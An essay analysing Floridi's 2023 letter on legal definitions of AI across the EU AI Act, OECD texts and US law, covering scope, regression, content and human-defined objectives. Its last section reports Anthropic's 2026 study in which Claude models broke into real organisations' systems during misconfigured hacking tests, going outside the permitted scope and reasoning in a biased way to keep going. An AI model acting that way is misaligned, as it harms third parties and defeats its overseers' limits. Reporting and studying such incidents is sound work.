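# Floridi's "Brussels-Washington Consensus" on the Legal Definition of AI

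## What is the paper, and which definitions of AI does it compare?

The "Brussels-Washington consensus" is Luciano Floridi's name for an agreement between the European Union and the United States about what counts as artificial intelligence (AI) in law. Floridi, a philosopher, proposed the idea in December 2023, when the EU was finishing its general law on AI, the AI Act, and President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. The two texts impose quite different duties on different people, but *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) compares only their definitions of AI.

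Floridi is known for his work in the philosophy of information, the study of what information is and what people owe one another in handling it. He directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale and has edited the journal *Philosophy & Technology* since 2010. The piece appeared there as a nine-page "editor letter", much of it tables of quoted definitions. Its tone is rather cheerful, and Floridi leaves the full comparison of the two documents to someone else.

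Floridi wrote the letter while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The journal accepted it on 4 December 2023, EU negotiators reached their political agreement on 8 December, and the letter went online on 27 December. Floridi therefore had the European Commission's draft of April 2021 (the Commission proposal) and the rival versions from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, but not the compromise. On the American side, he had the 2023 Executive Order, which Biden signed on 30 October and which takes its definition of AI from an earlier statute.

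Floridi argues that the Commission proposal and the 2023 Executive Order agree, "essentially, even if not entirely or ultimately", on what is and is not AI, and therefore on what the rules cover. For him, the most important part of this agreement is a phrase in both texts, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", because he reads it as putting responsibility for AI on people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of AI many governments borrow, had removed "human-defined" from its own wording a few weeks earlier. Floridi called that a mistake, so his letter does not welcome convergence on the OECD's new text.

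Floridi ends with his own definition. It keeps human-defined objectives and adds that AI learns from data and that it influences people as well as environments, two points he finds in none of the other definitions.

### Legal and scientific definitions

In Floridi's account, a scientific definition of AI would give necessary and sufficient conditions, which all AI systems and nothing else would meet. A legal definition only has to state explicitly which technology a law covers. A dishwasher manufacturer, for example, does not need a theory of intelligence, but does need to know whether the software in its machines makes it subject to the AI Act.

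Schuett (2019), in *A Legal Definition of AI*, drew much the same distinction four years earlier but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Schuett argued that legal definitions are working definitions, which must let a court determine precisely whether a particular system is AI, and that no definition of AI met this requirement. Schuett therefore advised lawmakers to avoid the term and define certain designs, use cases or capabilities instead. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, likewise observes that there is no broad consensus on the concept, although a law needs a precise one because the definition determines the law's scope.

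Floridi accepts the standard and says that definitions give regulation its clear and exact boundaries. He is more hopeful that one general sentence can meet that standard.

The OECD's own staff are less hopeful. *What is AI?* concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. Public opinion also shifts. Most people no longer think of optical character recognition as AI, though it uses textbook AI methods. The OECD countries chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because they considered a system more tangible for policy to work with. They also expected that anyone applying the definition might have to add criteria to narrow it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, point out that open-ended wording suits a non-binding standard such as the OECD's but causes problems when a binding law borrows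 it.

### The five wordings

Five definitions matter for judging Floridi's claim. The 2019 OECD definition is part of the Recommendation on AI that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019, and member countries approved the 2023 OECD definition that November. The US statutory definition is in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, and the 2023 Executive Order adopts that definition by reference. The other two are in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and in Article 3(1) of the final Act of 2024, which Floridi could not have seen when he wrote the paper.

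The columns below correspond to the four points on which Floridi compares the texts. His tables reproduce the first four definitions, and Sun and colleagues quote the main phrases of the fifth.

| Definition | Kind of thing defined | Objectives | Outputs | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 OECD definition | "machine-based system" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" |
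| US statutory definition | "machine-based system" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" |
| Commission proposal (2021) | "software" built with techniques listed in an annex | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" |
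| 2023 OECD definition | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Final AI Act, Article 3(1) | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the last two. The Commission proposal shares its objectives with the older pair, but it is the only one that starts from software and the only one that relies on a list of techniques. That long list includes machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches, which Floridi says covers essentially everything.

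Some of the wording falls outside the four columns. The US statutory definition has a second sentence on how AI works, in which systems use inputs from machines and humans to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to work out options. The 2023 OECD definition and the final AI Act cover all this with one verb, describing a system that "infers", from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs. The AI Act uses this capability to infer to distinguish AI from ordinary software. The OECD gives the example of a neural network that recognises objects. The network takes the pixels of an image as input, passes them through a long expression of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations, and outputs a label for the object.

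Both later texts also mention autonomy and adaptiveness. Adaptiveness is a system's ability to change its behaviour through learning once it is in use, as when voice recognition adjusts to its owner's voice. Neither definition requires adaptiveness, since systems "vary" in it under the OECD text and "may" exhibit it under the AI Act.

The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" in its definition because virtual environments are real too. Floridi agrees with this reasoning. He welcomed the change and the addition of "content", but he objected to what the definition says about objectives.

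### Where the wording came from

Floridi finds it plausible that the Commission proposal and the 2023 Executive Order both go back, at least indirectly, to a technical standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). He misnumbers it as ISO/IEC 23894. The title he gives and the web page in his footnote belong to ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). ISO/IEC 23894 is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). The wording he quotes is accurate. Clause 3.1.4 of ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

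The wrong number doesn't affect the argument, but Floridi's account of how the definitions are related is weaker. ISO and IEC published 22989 in July 2022, after both the US statute and the Commission proposal, so it could have influenced them only through drafts, which Floridi says had circulated since 2018. That is possible, but Floridi himself reproduces another text that is much closer to the American definition.

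Floridi's table of OECD definitions gives the older wording in a long form. After human-defined objectives, it lists three steps: perceiving environments, abstracting the perceptions into models, and using "model inference to formulate options for information or action". The US statutory definition has the same steps in the same order and nearly the same words. Its drafters changed "and/or" to "and", cut a parenthesis that allowed for models made manually, and omitted a closing sentence about autonomy. ISO's definition contains none of the three steps.

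In *Lineage Entries*, Custis, Walker and colleagues also trace the statute's definition to the OECD. Congress had already defined AI in a defence act for fiscal year 2019, by comparing machines with human thinking and acting. In the 2020 Act, it wanted a single definition for civilian and military agencies, and it adopted the one the United States had just endorsed internationally.

Floridi is astonished that the 2023 Executive Order leaves "content" out of its list of outputs. One explanation he offers is that the 2020 Act, which focused on defence and security, had little use for it. It is more likely that the drafters copied the list from the OECD, whose 2019 definition has exactly the same three outputs and was not written with defence in mind.

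Floridi labels the OECD's older definition "OECD18", which dates it a year before the Recommendation. The label probably refers to when it was drafted, since the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* dates the expert group's description of an AI system to 2018. The Recommendation contains only a short form, with one sentence on objectives, outputs and environments and another on autonomy. The long form is in the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, which includes the phrase "human-defined objectives" and credits the whole passage to the expert group.

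The definition in the group's own 2019 report, as quoted by Sun and colleagues, is similar but not identical. It includes the same three steps in slightly different words, but in it an AI system influences its environment "for a given set of Objectives", with no adjective before "Objectives". So the experts supplied the definition's structure, but someone else may have added the word Floridi cares about most between their deliberations and the text that governments adopted. It is unclear who added it, or why.

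The frame comes from an older source. According to Sun and colleagues, the expert group named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* as its conceptual basis. Russell and Norvig describe AI in terms of agents, which perceive their environment through sensors and act on it through actuators. An agent's "agent function" maps every sequence of perceptions to an action. The expert group kept the sensors and actuators and renamed the function "operational logic". That is why legal definitions of AI on both sides of the Atlantic refer to inputs and influencing environments, terms most people wouldn't use to describe a chatbot. Floridi cites the same textbook, but only to note that it refers to human-defined objectives in a different sense.

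Floridi's guess about ISO fits the Commission proposal best. The proposal's list of outputs begins with "content", as ISO's does, while the 2019 OECD definition and the US statute do not list content first. But the proposal also describes AI as "influencing the environments", which is OECD language with no counterpart in ISO's definition. Sun and colleagues trace it to the OECD. Judging from the wording alone, a drafter could have drawn on both documents.

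### The drafts in their proper order

Floridi complains that the Commission's definition was revised twice and got worse each time. He reads the Council's version as a partial repair of Parliament's, saying that Parliament introduced "explicit or implicit" objectives and the Council "luckily" dropped the change. But the Council could not have dropped it, because it adopted its position on 6 December 2022, before Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023. Floridi was probably following the negotiators' comparison table, which puts Parliament's column before the Council's.

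Floridi found enough good in the Council's draft to expect that the consensus might yet prevail in the final agreement. His mistake about the dates makes that outcome look more likely than it was, because the later draft was further from the consensus wording. The Council had already reduced "human-defined objectives" to "objectives" in 2022, and Parliament then added "explicit or implicit". By the time Floridi wrote, neither draft under negotiation contained "human-defined objectives", the phrase at the centre of his consensus.

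The order of events also gives reason to doubt that the EU simply copied the OECD. Parliament's draft had "explicit or implicit" objectives five months before the OECD countries approved the same words, though OECD drafts may have circulated earlier. The OECD said it had hurried its update partly to align its definition with rules being prepared in the EU and Japan. Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the EU and the OECD. The Council's draft already said that the system "infers how to achieve" its objectives, a phrase Floridi called confusing and conceptually wrong. The final AI Act kept the verb "infers", but the system now infers how to generate outputs.

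## How far do the definitions agree on what counts as AI?

Two definitions agree on what counts as AI if they include and exclude the same systems, even if their wording differs. Floridi mostly compares wording. In his summary of the consensus, AI is an artefact that, for human-defined objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence some environment. This definition is very broad, and applying it to actual products shows that the texts it summarises agree less than they seem to.

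### Software, machines and fridges

Floridi says that, read strictly, the Commission proposal covers only software, while the American phrase "machine-based system" also covers hardware. He fears that the software-only wording will discourage innovation. Makers of fridges, dishwashers and even cars might remove AI from their products, or never add it, so that the law doesn't apply. He calls this "de-AI-ing". He adds that cars with AI may nevertheless sell so much better that their makers accept the cost of compliance. His solution is an AI Act that "applies without hurting". It would cover a fridge with AI, but the maker would face no significant costs because the risk is low.

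The fear is reasonable, but the same incentive exists under any definition that determines who has legal duties. A manufacturer that removes a learned model from its fridge escapes a law on AI machines just as easily as a law on AI software. The final AI Act's use of "machine-based" therefore changed little, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, adopted in July 2025, interprets "machine" to include hardware, software and even biological systems that can compute.

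Floridi's summary of the consensus fits even a fridge with a fixed rule, which starts the compressor when the temperature rises above five degrees and stops it at three. People chose the objective, the output is a decision, and the decision changes the environment inside the cabinet. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a revised version of the 2019 paper, Schuett raised the general objection that many systems clearly need no regulation even though they generate outputs for human-defined objectives and influence their environment.

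The two texts Floridi pairs may disagree about whether this fridge is AI. The second sentence of the US statutory definition describes systems that use models. A thermostat rule has no model, so a court that treated the sentence as a requirement would not count the fridge as AI. The Commission proposal relied on its annex of techniques instead. If the annex covers essentially everything, as Floridi says, the fridge counts as AI under the proposal.

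Every definition in the comparison covers a fridge that predicts when its owners will cook and cools the cabinet in advance, using a model the manufacturer trained on door-opening records from thousands of households.

The final AI Act separates the two fridges by whether the system infers how to generate its outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, divides inference into two parts. A system in use obtains outputs from its inputs, and a system being built derives models or algorithms from data. The European Commission emphasizes the second part. It accepts machine learning as well as logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. Systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons" are not AI. The thermostat therefore doesn't count as AI, but the trained fridge does, even if its model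 never changes after it leaves the factory.

The Commission also describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition:

| Excluded group | Examples | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth | They improve computing performance and do not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way" |
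| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a preset formula | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction systems | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

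A fridge that predicted today's door openings from last week's average would presumably belong in the last group, although it uses data.

Whether a fridge counts as AI makes little practical difference. The Commission says the Act will impose no regulatory requirements on the "vast majority" of systems that qualify as AI. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if EU product law requires a third party to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), many smart home appliances don't meet these conditions. AI that adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits isn't a safety component if its failure would mean only discomfort or a higher bill. AI that optimises combustion in a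 gas appliance may be one, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance in cars as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision.

This is more or less the solution Floridi asked for. The fridge maker still has to work out how its product is classified. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, found that they often had trouble telling whether a system met the definition, though it collected its data before the Commission issued any guidance. Appliance makers seem to want AI in their products. Their European association is asking for help in adding it, while warning against "overly burdensome or unclear rules", according to HA Factory's *APPLiA's considerations on the AI Continent Action Plan*.

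### The dispute over regression

Borderline cases matter much more where the duties are heavy, as in credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Many lenders score applicants by logistic regression, a statistical method that multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. In February 2025, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Commission departments disagreed over whether this method counted as AI, and that the dispute had delayed the guidelines.

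The resulting paragraph is hard to follow. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The stated reason is that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that one sign of this is their many years of use.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, point out that this conflicts with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. They also find the reference to optimisation confusing, because fitting a regression, like training most other machine-learning models, is itself an optimisation and normally has nothing to do with speeding up an optimisation method. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties noticed the same contradiction. In *AI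 system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argues for a narrow reading, in which regression is outside the Act only when it serves to speed up optimisation and is inside when it helps make decisions about people. But *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) takes the guidelines to exclude linear and logistic regression outright. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

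Poretschkin and Naeven show how fine the line could be. They grade systems by how much the data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

- At level 0, people fix the whole rule.
- At level 1, data set the numbers in a formula that people have chosen.
- At level 2, data select among options that people have listed.
- At level 3, data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the input, as neural networks do.

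They then built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both use logistic regression as their final step. An algorithm chose the cut-off points (between income brackets, for example) and the variables to keep for one scorecard, while the researchers chose them by hand for the other, using summary statistics.

The two scorecards gave nearly the same results. The automated one reached 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502 on a common measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was somewhat larger, 0.374 against 0.360, on a measure better suited to rare defaults. For borrowers with one earlier payment 30 to 59 days late, one card subtracts 13 points and the other 14. Yet the automated scorecard is at level 3, which the authors consider clearly AI under the Act, while the manual one is at level 1, which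 the Commission's paragraph may exclude.

So Floridi's worry about products that avoid AI seems more serious for banks than for kitchens. A lender could perhaps leave the scope of the Act by giving up very little accuracy, and the applicant would get much the same score. It is unclear how many firms would do this. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, but they found little documentation so far of firms changing products to avoid the Act.

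Simple methods can also do serious harm. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of UK regulators, who in 2020 used decades-old statistical methods to assign grades for school exams cancelled because of the pandemic. The grades raised the same concerns about bias as complex AI does, and senior officials resigned. O'Shaughnessy advises starting with a broad definition and narrowing it only where enforcement requires it or where a particular harm comes only from complex systems.

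### Content and environments

Floridi concludes that the definition in the 2023 US Executive Order does not, strictly speaking, cover a lot of generative AI, because its list of outputs omits "content" and has no "such as" to keep it open. O'Shaughnessy had made the same point about the 2019 OECD definition more than a year earlier, but more cautiously, writing that it "arguably" excluded such systems.

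Floridi's conclusion is wrong about the order. The order separately defines generative AI as a "class of AI models" that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content, including images, videos, audio and text. It isn't sensible to read the order as leaving out systems that it expressly classes as AI. Floridi doesn't mention this second definition.

Floridi has a better case against the US statutory definition, which must stand on its own when another law borrows it. Whether that definition covers generative AI depends on whether content is a kind of prediction. When the OECD added "content" to its own definition in 2023, it explained that content is "technically" a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that the new word only made clear that generative AI was covered. This reasoning works well for a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word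 or piece of a word and adding it to the text. The European Commission likewise accepts that content can be described as a sequence of predictions or decisions, and says the Act lists it separately because generative AI has become so common. A judge might still hesitate to call a song a prediction. Adding "content" to the US definition would do no harm, and Floridi is right to want it, but its absence is a drafting weakness and probably not a gap in what the law covers.

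The definitions differ even less on environments. Some wording has "real or virtual", some has "physical or virtual" and some has no adjective, but Floridi thinks that all the definitions cover both physical and digital spaces. He sees some use in making this explicit where the concern is cyberwar. He had also heard that the EU chose "physical or virtual" so that it could later extend the Act to the metaverse. This element excludes hardly any systems from the definition, since even the thermostat influences the air around the milk.

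Floridi then extends "environment" to the natural environment, writing that AI should serve it as well as humanity and that AI's objectives should be "socially preferable and at least ecologically sustainable". In the definitions, though, an environment is whatever surroundings a system's outputs can affect. His demand is about how people should use AI and has no bearing on what counts as AI, because a wasteful data centre and an efficient one run AI in the same legal sense.

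### Floridi's verdict on the drafts

Floridi writes that the two revisions of the Commission's definition "made mincemeat of a good starting point", though he approves of several changes. He thinks Parliament was right to replace "software" with "machine-based system", and that the Council's "system" is even better. He welcomes the removal of the annex from both drafts as a simplification. He also likes that the Council kept "content" and left "environments" without adjectives, because people no longer live separate lives online and offline.

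Apart from the wording on objectives, Floridi objects mostly to vagueness. He finds the Council's phrase "elements of autonomy" uninformative, and he considers its statement that a system produces "system-generated outputs" true but useless, because any output a system produces is system-generated.

These criticisms of the prose are fair, but once the annex is removed, something else has to exclude the thermostat. The Council's draft relied on the verb "infers", together with recitals on machine learning and on logic- and knowledge-based approaches. (According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the draft listed logistic regression as machine learning, the opposite of what the 2025 guidelines seem to imply.) Floridi rejects the Council's use of "infers" and welcomes the annex's removal, so his own definition needs another way to tell AI from ordinary machines.

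### Floridi's own definition

Floridi's definition includes learning, which he considers fundamental to what sets new forms of AI apart from other artefacts. By learning, he means the ability to train on past data and to improve performance based on one's own output. He defines AI as an "engineered system" that can produce content, predictions and other outputs in pursuit of human-defined objectives. Such a system can also learn from data, "improve its own behaviour" and affect both people and environments. The definition joins these abilities with "and", so a system apparently needs all of them.

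Floridi's definition excludes the thermostat, which is an improvement on the consensus wording. A medical expert system is a harder case. Suppose that doctors write hundreds of rules linking symptoms to diseases, and a program chains the rules together to suggest a diagnosis. Floridi's definition doesn't count this system as AI, because it learns nothing from data and improves only when somebody edits the rules. The definition therefore excludes a whole family of logic- and knowledge-based techniques, although Floridi had just called the Commission's annex, which includes them, "necessarily and sufficiently inclusive".

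The AI Act probably covers the expert system, but the evidence is mixed. In its guidelines, the European Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written before the guidelines appeared, interpreted the Act as excluding handwritten rule systems, even complex ones used for risky purposes. It says expert systems that reason from a large store of knowledge might be an exception. It also reports that the legal scholar Krönke disagrees and wants the Act to apply to complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as other AI.

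The OECD and the EU define AI in almost the same words, but they classify similar chess programs differently. The OECD's example of hand-built AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of the game, but its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how play might continue. The European Commission does not count classical heuristics as AI, and its example of one is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by formula, which is essentially how Deep Blue worked.

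A language model that its developer doesn't update after release raises a different problem for Floridi's definition. The model learned from data during training, when it predicted the next word in a text and the training procedure compared the prediction with the actual word and adjusted the model. If that counts as improving its own behaviour, the model is AI. But Floridi lists improvement alongside generating outputs and influencing people, which a system does in use, and this model doesn't change in use. On that stricter reading, one of the most familiar kinds of AI would fall outside the definition for as long as its developer didn't update it. Floridi surely didn't intend this, but a provider's lawyer might argue it.

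The AI Act avoids the difficulty because it makes adaptiveness optional. The European Commission adds that the elements of the definition need not all be present during both development and use, so learning that ended before release is enough. Floridi could fix his definition by requiring only that a system has learned from data at some stage, though this would still exclude the expert system.

At least one later paper adopts Floridi's definition word for word. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military systems, from target recommendation to logistics, and argue that critics and regulators should name the particular system they mean instead of talking about "AI". They still need a working definition of AI. They acknowledge that Floridi's is legal and not scientific, but think this suits them because most critical debates about AI are ethical and legal.

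Wood and colleagues prefer Floridi's definition to Russell and Norvig's description of AI as the study and construction of agents that "do the right thing", given an objective. They say that "right thing" invites confusion in a discussion of ethics, and that the description arguably covers a toaster, which does the right thing when it toasts bread properly. Floridi's definition excludes the toaster, but only because of the learning requirement he added himself. Wood and colleagues also describe his definition as following the views of the European Union and the United States. For the EU, that was true of the 2021 proposal, but by February 2026 the AI Act had been in force for a year and a half with different wording.

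## Must an AI system's objectives be defined by humans?

Floridi's view of responsibility depends on a phrase shared by the two texts he discusses, "human-defined objectives". He takes it to recognise "the entirely and only human nature" of any goal pursued with AI. If every goal is human, people are behind whatever goes wrong, including mistakes, biased results and discrimination. One must therefore "cherche l'humanité", a play on the detective's maxim "cherchez la femme" ("look for the woman"). Floridi considers talk of what AI does or wants "silly at best, and an intentional distraction at worst", because it draws attention away from the people and organisations responsible.

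Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects most applicants from one part of a city, and the bank says the algorithm decided. Floridi would answer that people chose what the system should predict and picked the data, and that someone at the bank put the scores to use.

Companies sometimes try this kind of excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) point to a possible incentive: if the public accepts that AI models are "agentic", blame can shift from companies and developers to opaque neural networks. Floridi is right about the danger, but the tribunal didn't need a definition of AI to deal with it. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

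Floridi also distinguishes the legal phrase from a similar idea in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the two legal texts, as he reads them, human objectives guide and constrain how a system works. In the textbook, they are an external standard that people use to judge its performance. Because a system can exceed such a standard, Floridi thinks the textbook sense allows for AI that outperforms any objective people set.

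These two senses are hard to distinguish in practice because developers often build a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system until the score improves. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The robot then meets the objective a person defined for it but leaves the floor dirty.

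### The OECD's reasons for the change

Floridi hoped that lobbying had not forced the OECD to drop "human-defined". He wrote that the new distinction between explicit and implicit objectives "classically makes no difference" and probably makes no sense. He also feared that dropping the phrase "opens the door to potential sci-fi scenarios", in which AI systems have minds and selfish objectives of their own.

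The OECD did have a meaning in mind. It posted the new definition on LinkedIn, received what it called an unprecedented number of comments, and responded with a short explanation. Implicit objectives, according to the OECD, include those of systems "capable of learning new objectives". In *What is AI?*, the OECD went further and described four kinds of objective, which may overlap in a single system:

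| Kind of objective | Where it comes from | The OECD's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | The developer encodes it directly, for instance as a function to maximise | Simple classifiers, game-playing systems, planning algorithms |
| Implicit in rules and policies | People write rules for what to do, and the purpose behind the rules stays outside the system | A driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" |
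| Implicit in training data | The system learns to emulate data that carry the objective | A large language model trained to imitate how people use language |
| Not fully known in advance | The system learns what people want by interacting with them | A recommender system that gradually narrows down a user's preferences |

The distinction matters to anyone who has to check a system. An engineer can read an explicit objective in the code. The driving system's code refers to red lights but not to accidents, although its designer could easily explain that the goal is to avoid them. With a language model, as the OECD acknowledges, even the engineer may not know which objectives are implicit in the data.

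Floridi could reply that most of the objectives in this table still come from people. People wrote the traffic rule, and the preferences that a recommender system learns belong to its users. The language model is a harder case for him, because people wrote the text it learned from for countless purposes of their own, and nobody chose among these purposes for the model. Custis and colleagues think the new wording, "explicit or implicit", also seems to capture the principles used in constitutional AI. In this method, people write general principles, which are more abstract than objectives, and other AI models use them to guide a model's training.

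The OECD states that one can always trace an AI system's objective-setting and development back to a human who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. It adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to cut a warehouse's energy bill, and the system instructs a second one to keep the lights off after six. The instruction is easy to trace back to the manager, even though the manager may never have thought about the lights. The OECD's position supports Floridi's only in part, because he claims that the objective is entirely human, not just that it can be traced to a person.

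The OECD's definition also "intentionally does not address" liability and responsibility for harm, because in the OECD's view these ultimately rest with humans and each jurisdiction should be free to decide how to regulate. The OECD and Floridi therefore agree that people must be responsible for AI, but Floridi wants the definition to express this, while the OECD wants it only to identify the systems and expects legislators to assign responsibility elsewhere.

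### Providers and deployers

The AI Act follows the OECD's approach, using separate definitions to determine who has duties. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. For a high-risk system, the provider is responsible for managing risks, documenting the system and ensuring that its design lets people oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

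A software firm might sell a chain of shops a program for ranking job applicants that learned from the chain's past hiring and ranks women lower. Neither company had this as an objective. If responsibility fell on whoever defined the objective, the two could argue for years about what the program's objective was. The Act instead bases responsibility on who put the system on the market and who used it, which is much easier to establish.

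People can also be held responsible for an AI system without having defined its objectives. In many countries, a dog's owner has to pay when the dog bites someone, even though the owner didn't define the dog's objectives. Floridi infers human responsibility from human goals, but legislators can impose that responsibility directly.

The Act covers what people want from a system under the term "intended purpose", which it defines as the use for which the provider intends the system. Recital 12 notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The provider of the hiring program, for example, intended it to find good staff, whatever objective the program learned from the data. Intended purpose is close to the human element Floridi wanted to preserve, and it is more useful in this form because an inspector can compare it with what the system does.

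Floridi's phrase could still have a modest benefit, though it also carries a risk. Courts read the parts of a law together, so a definition that mentions people might make a judge less patient with a company that blames its software.

### Could learned goals put a system outside the law?

Suppose a law adopts Floridi's phrase and covers only systems that pursue human-defined objectives. A regulator investigates a video platform whose recommender system has learned to keep teenagers watching by showing them distressing clips. Nobody at the company chose this as an aim. The company's lawyer could protect the people Floridi wants to find by arguing that the system learned its objectives from data, so it is not AI under the law and the company owes none of the duties.

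The argument would probably fail, because the company presumably did set some objective, such as viewing time. The Commission proposal and the US statutory definition also cover any system that "can" generate outputs for human-defined objectives, even if it also does other things, and a recommender system can. A judge would also be reluctant to let a system escape regulation because its maker had lost control of it. The loophole is small, but it remains in US law because the statute still contains the phrase.

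Requiring an AI system's objectives to be human-defined also creates a difficulty for Floridi's position. If all AI pursues only human objectives, as he believes, the requirement excludes nothing, and a legislator could delete it without changing what the law covers. If some AI pursues other objectives, the requirement excludes some of the systems that most need regulating. The OECD's wording avoids the problem because it covers a system whatever the source of its objectives.

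Researchers have to study how AI systems behave to find out whether they acquire goals that nobody intended. Neither wording can settle this, just as legally defining a car as a vehicle that goes where its driver steers it would not stop cars from skidding on ice.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Its fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four such incidents. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

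Much of this supports Floridi. The people behind the technology are easy to identify. An outside partner built the tests, and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it puts on its released models. Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task", coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, except in some cases when they tried to abandon it.

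Yet Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning roughly that the models did not behave as a well-designed model should. It found them reckless, or willing to cause harm to finish the task, and biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Researchers restarted it from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

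Anthropic then built a simulated test in which a misconfigured exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Still, the gap suggests that the recklessness depends on the model as well as the task. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and couldn't find a single root cause.

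People defined the objective in every one of these runs, and the harm came from how the models pursued it. Floridi's phrase describes the incidents accurately, but it would not have helped anyone foresee them. The incidents also don't show that a system had adopted a new final goal, so they are weak evidence for the scenarios he dismisses.

The incidents also complicate his point about distraction. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Floridi would surely approve of that correction, but it led Anthropic to place more blame on the models' behaviour, and thus on its own training. An account that mentioned only the misconfigured network would have been more comfortable for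 the company. Describing how a model reasons can help identify the people responsible, as long as nobody treats the description as an excuse.

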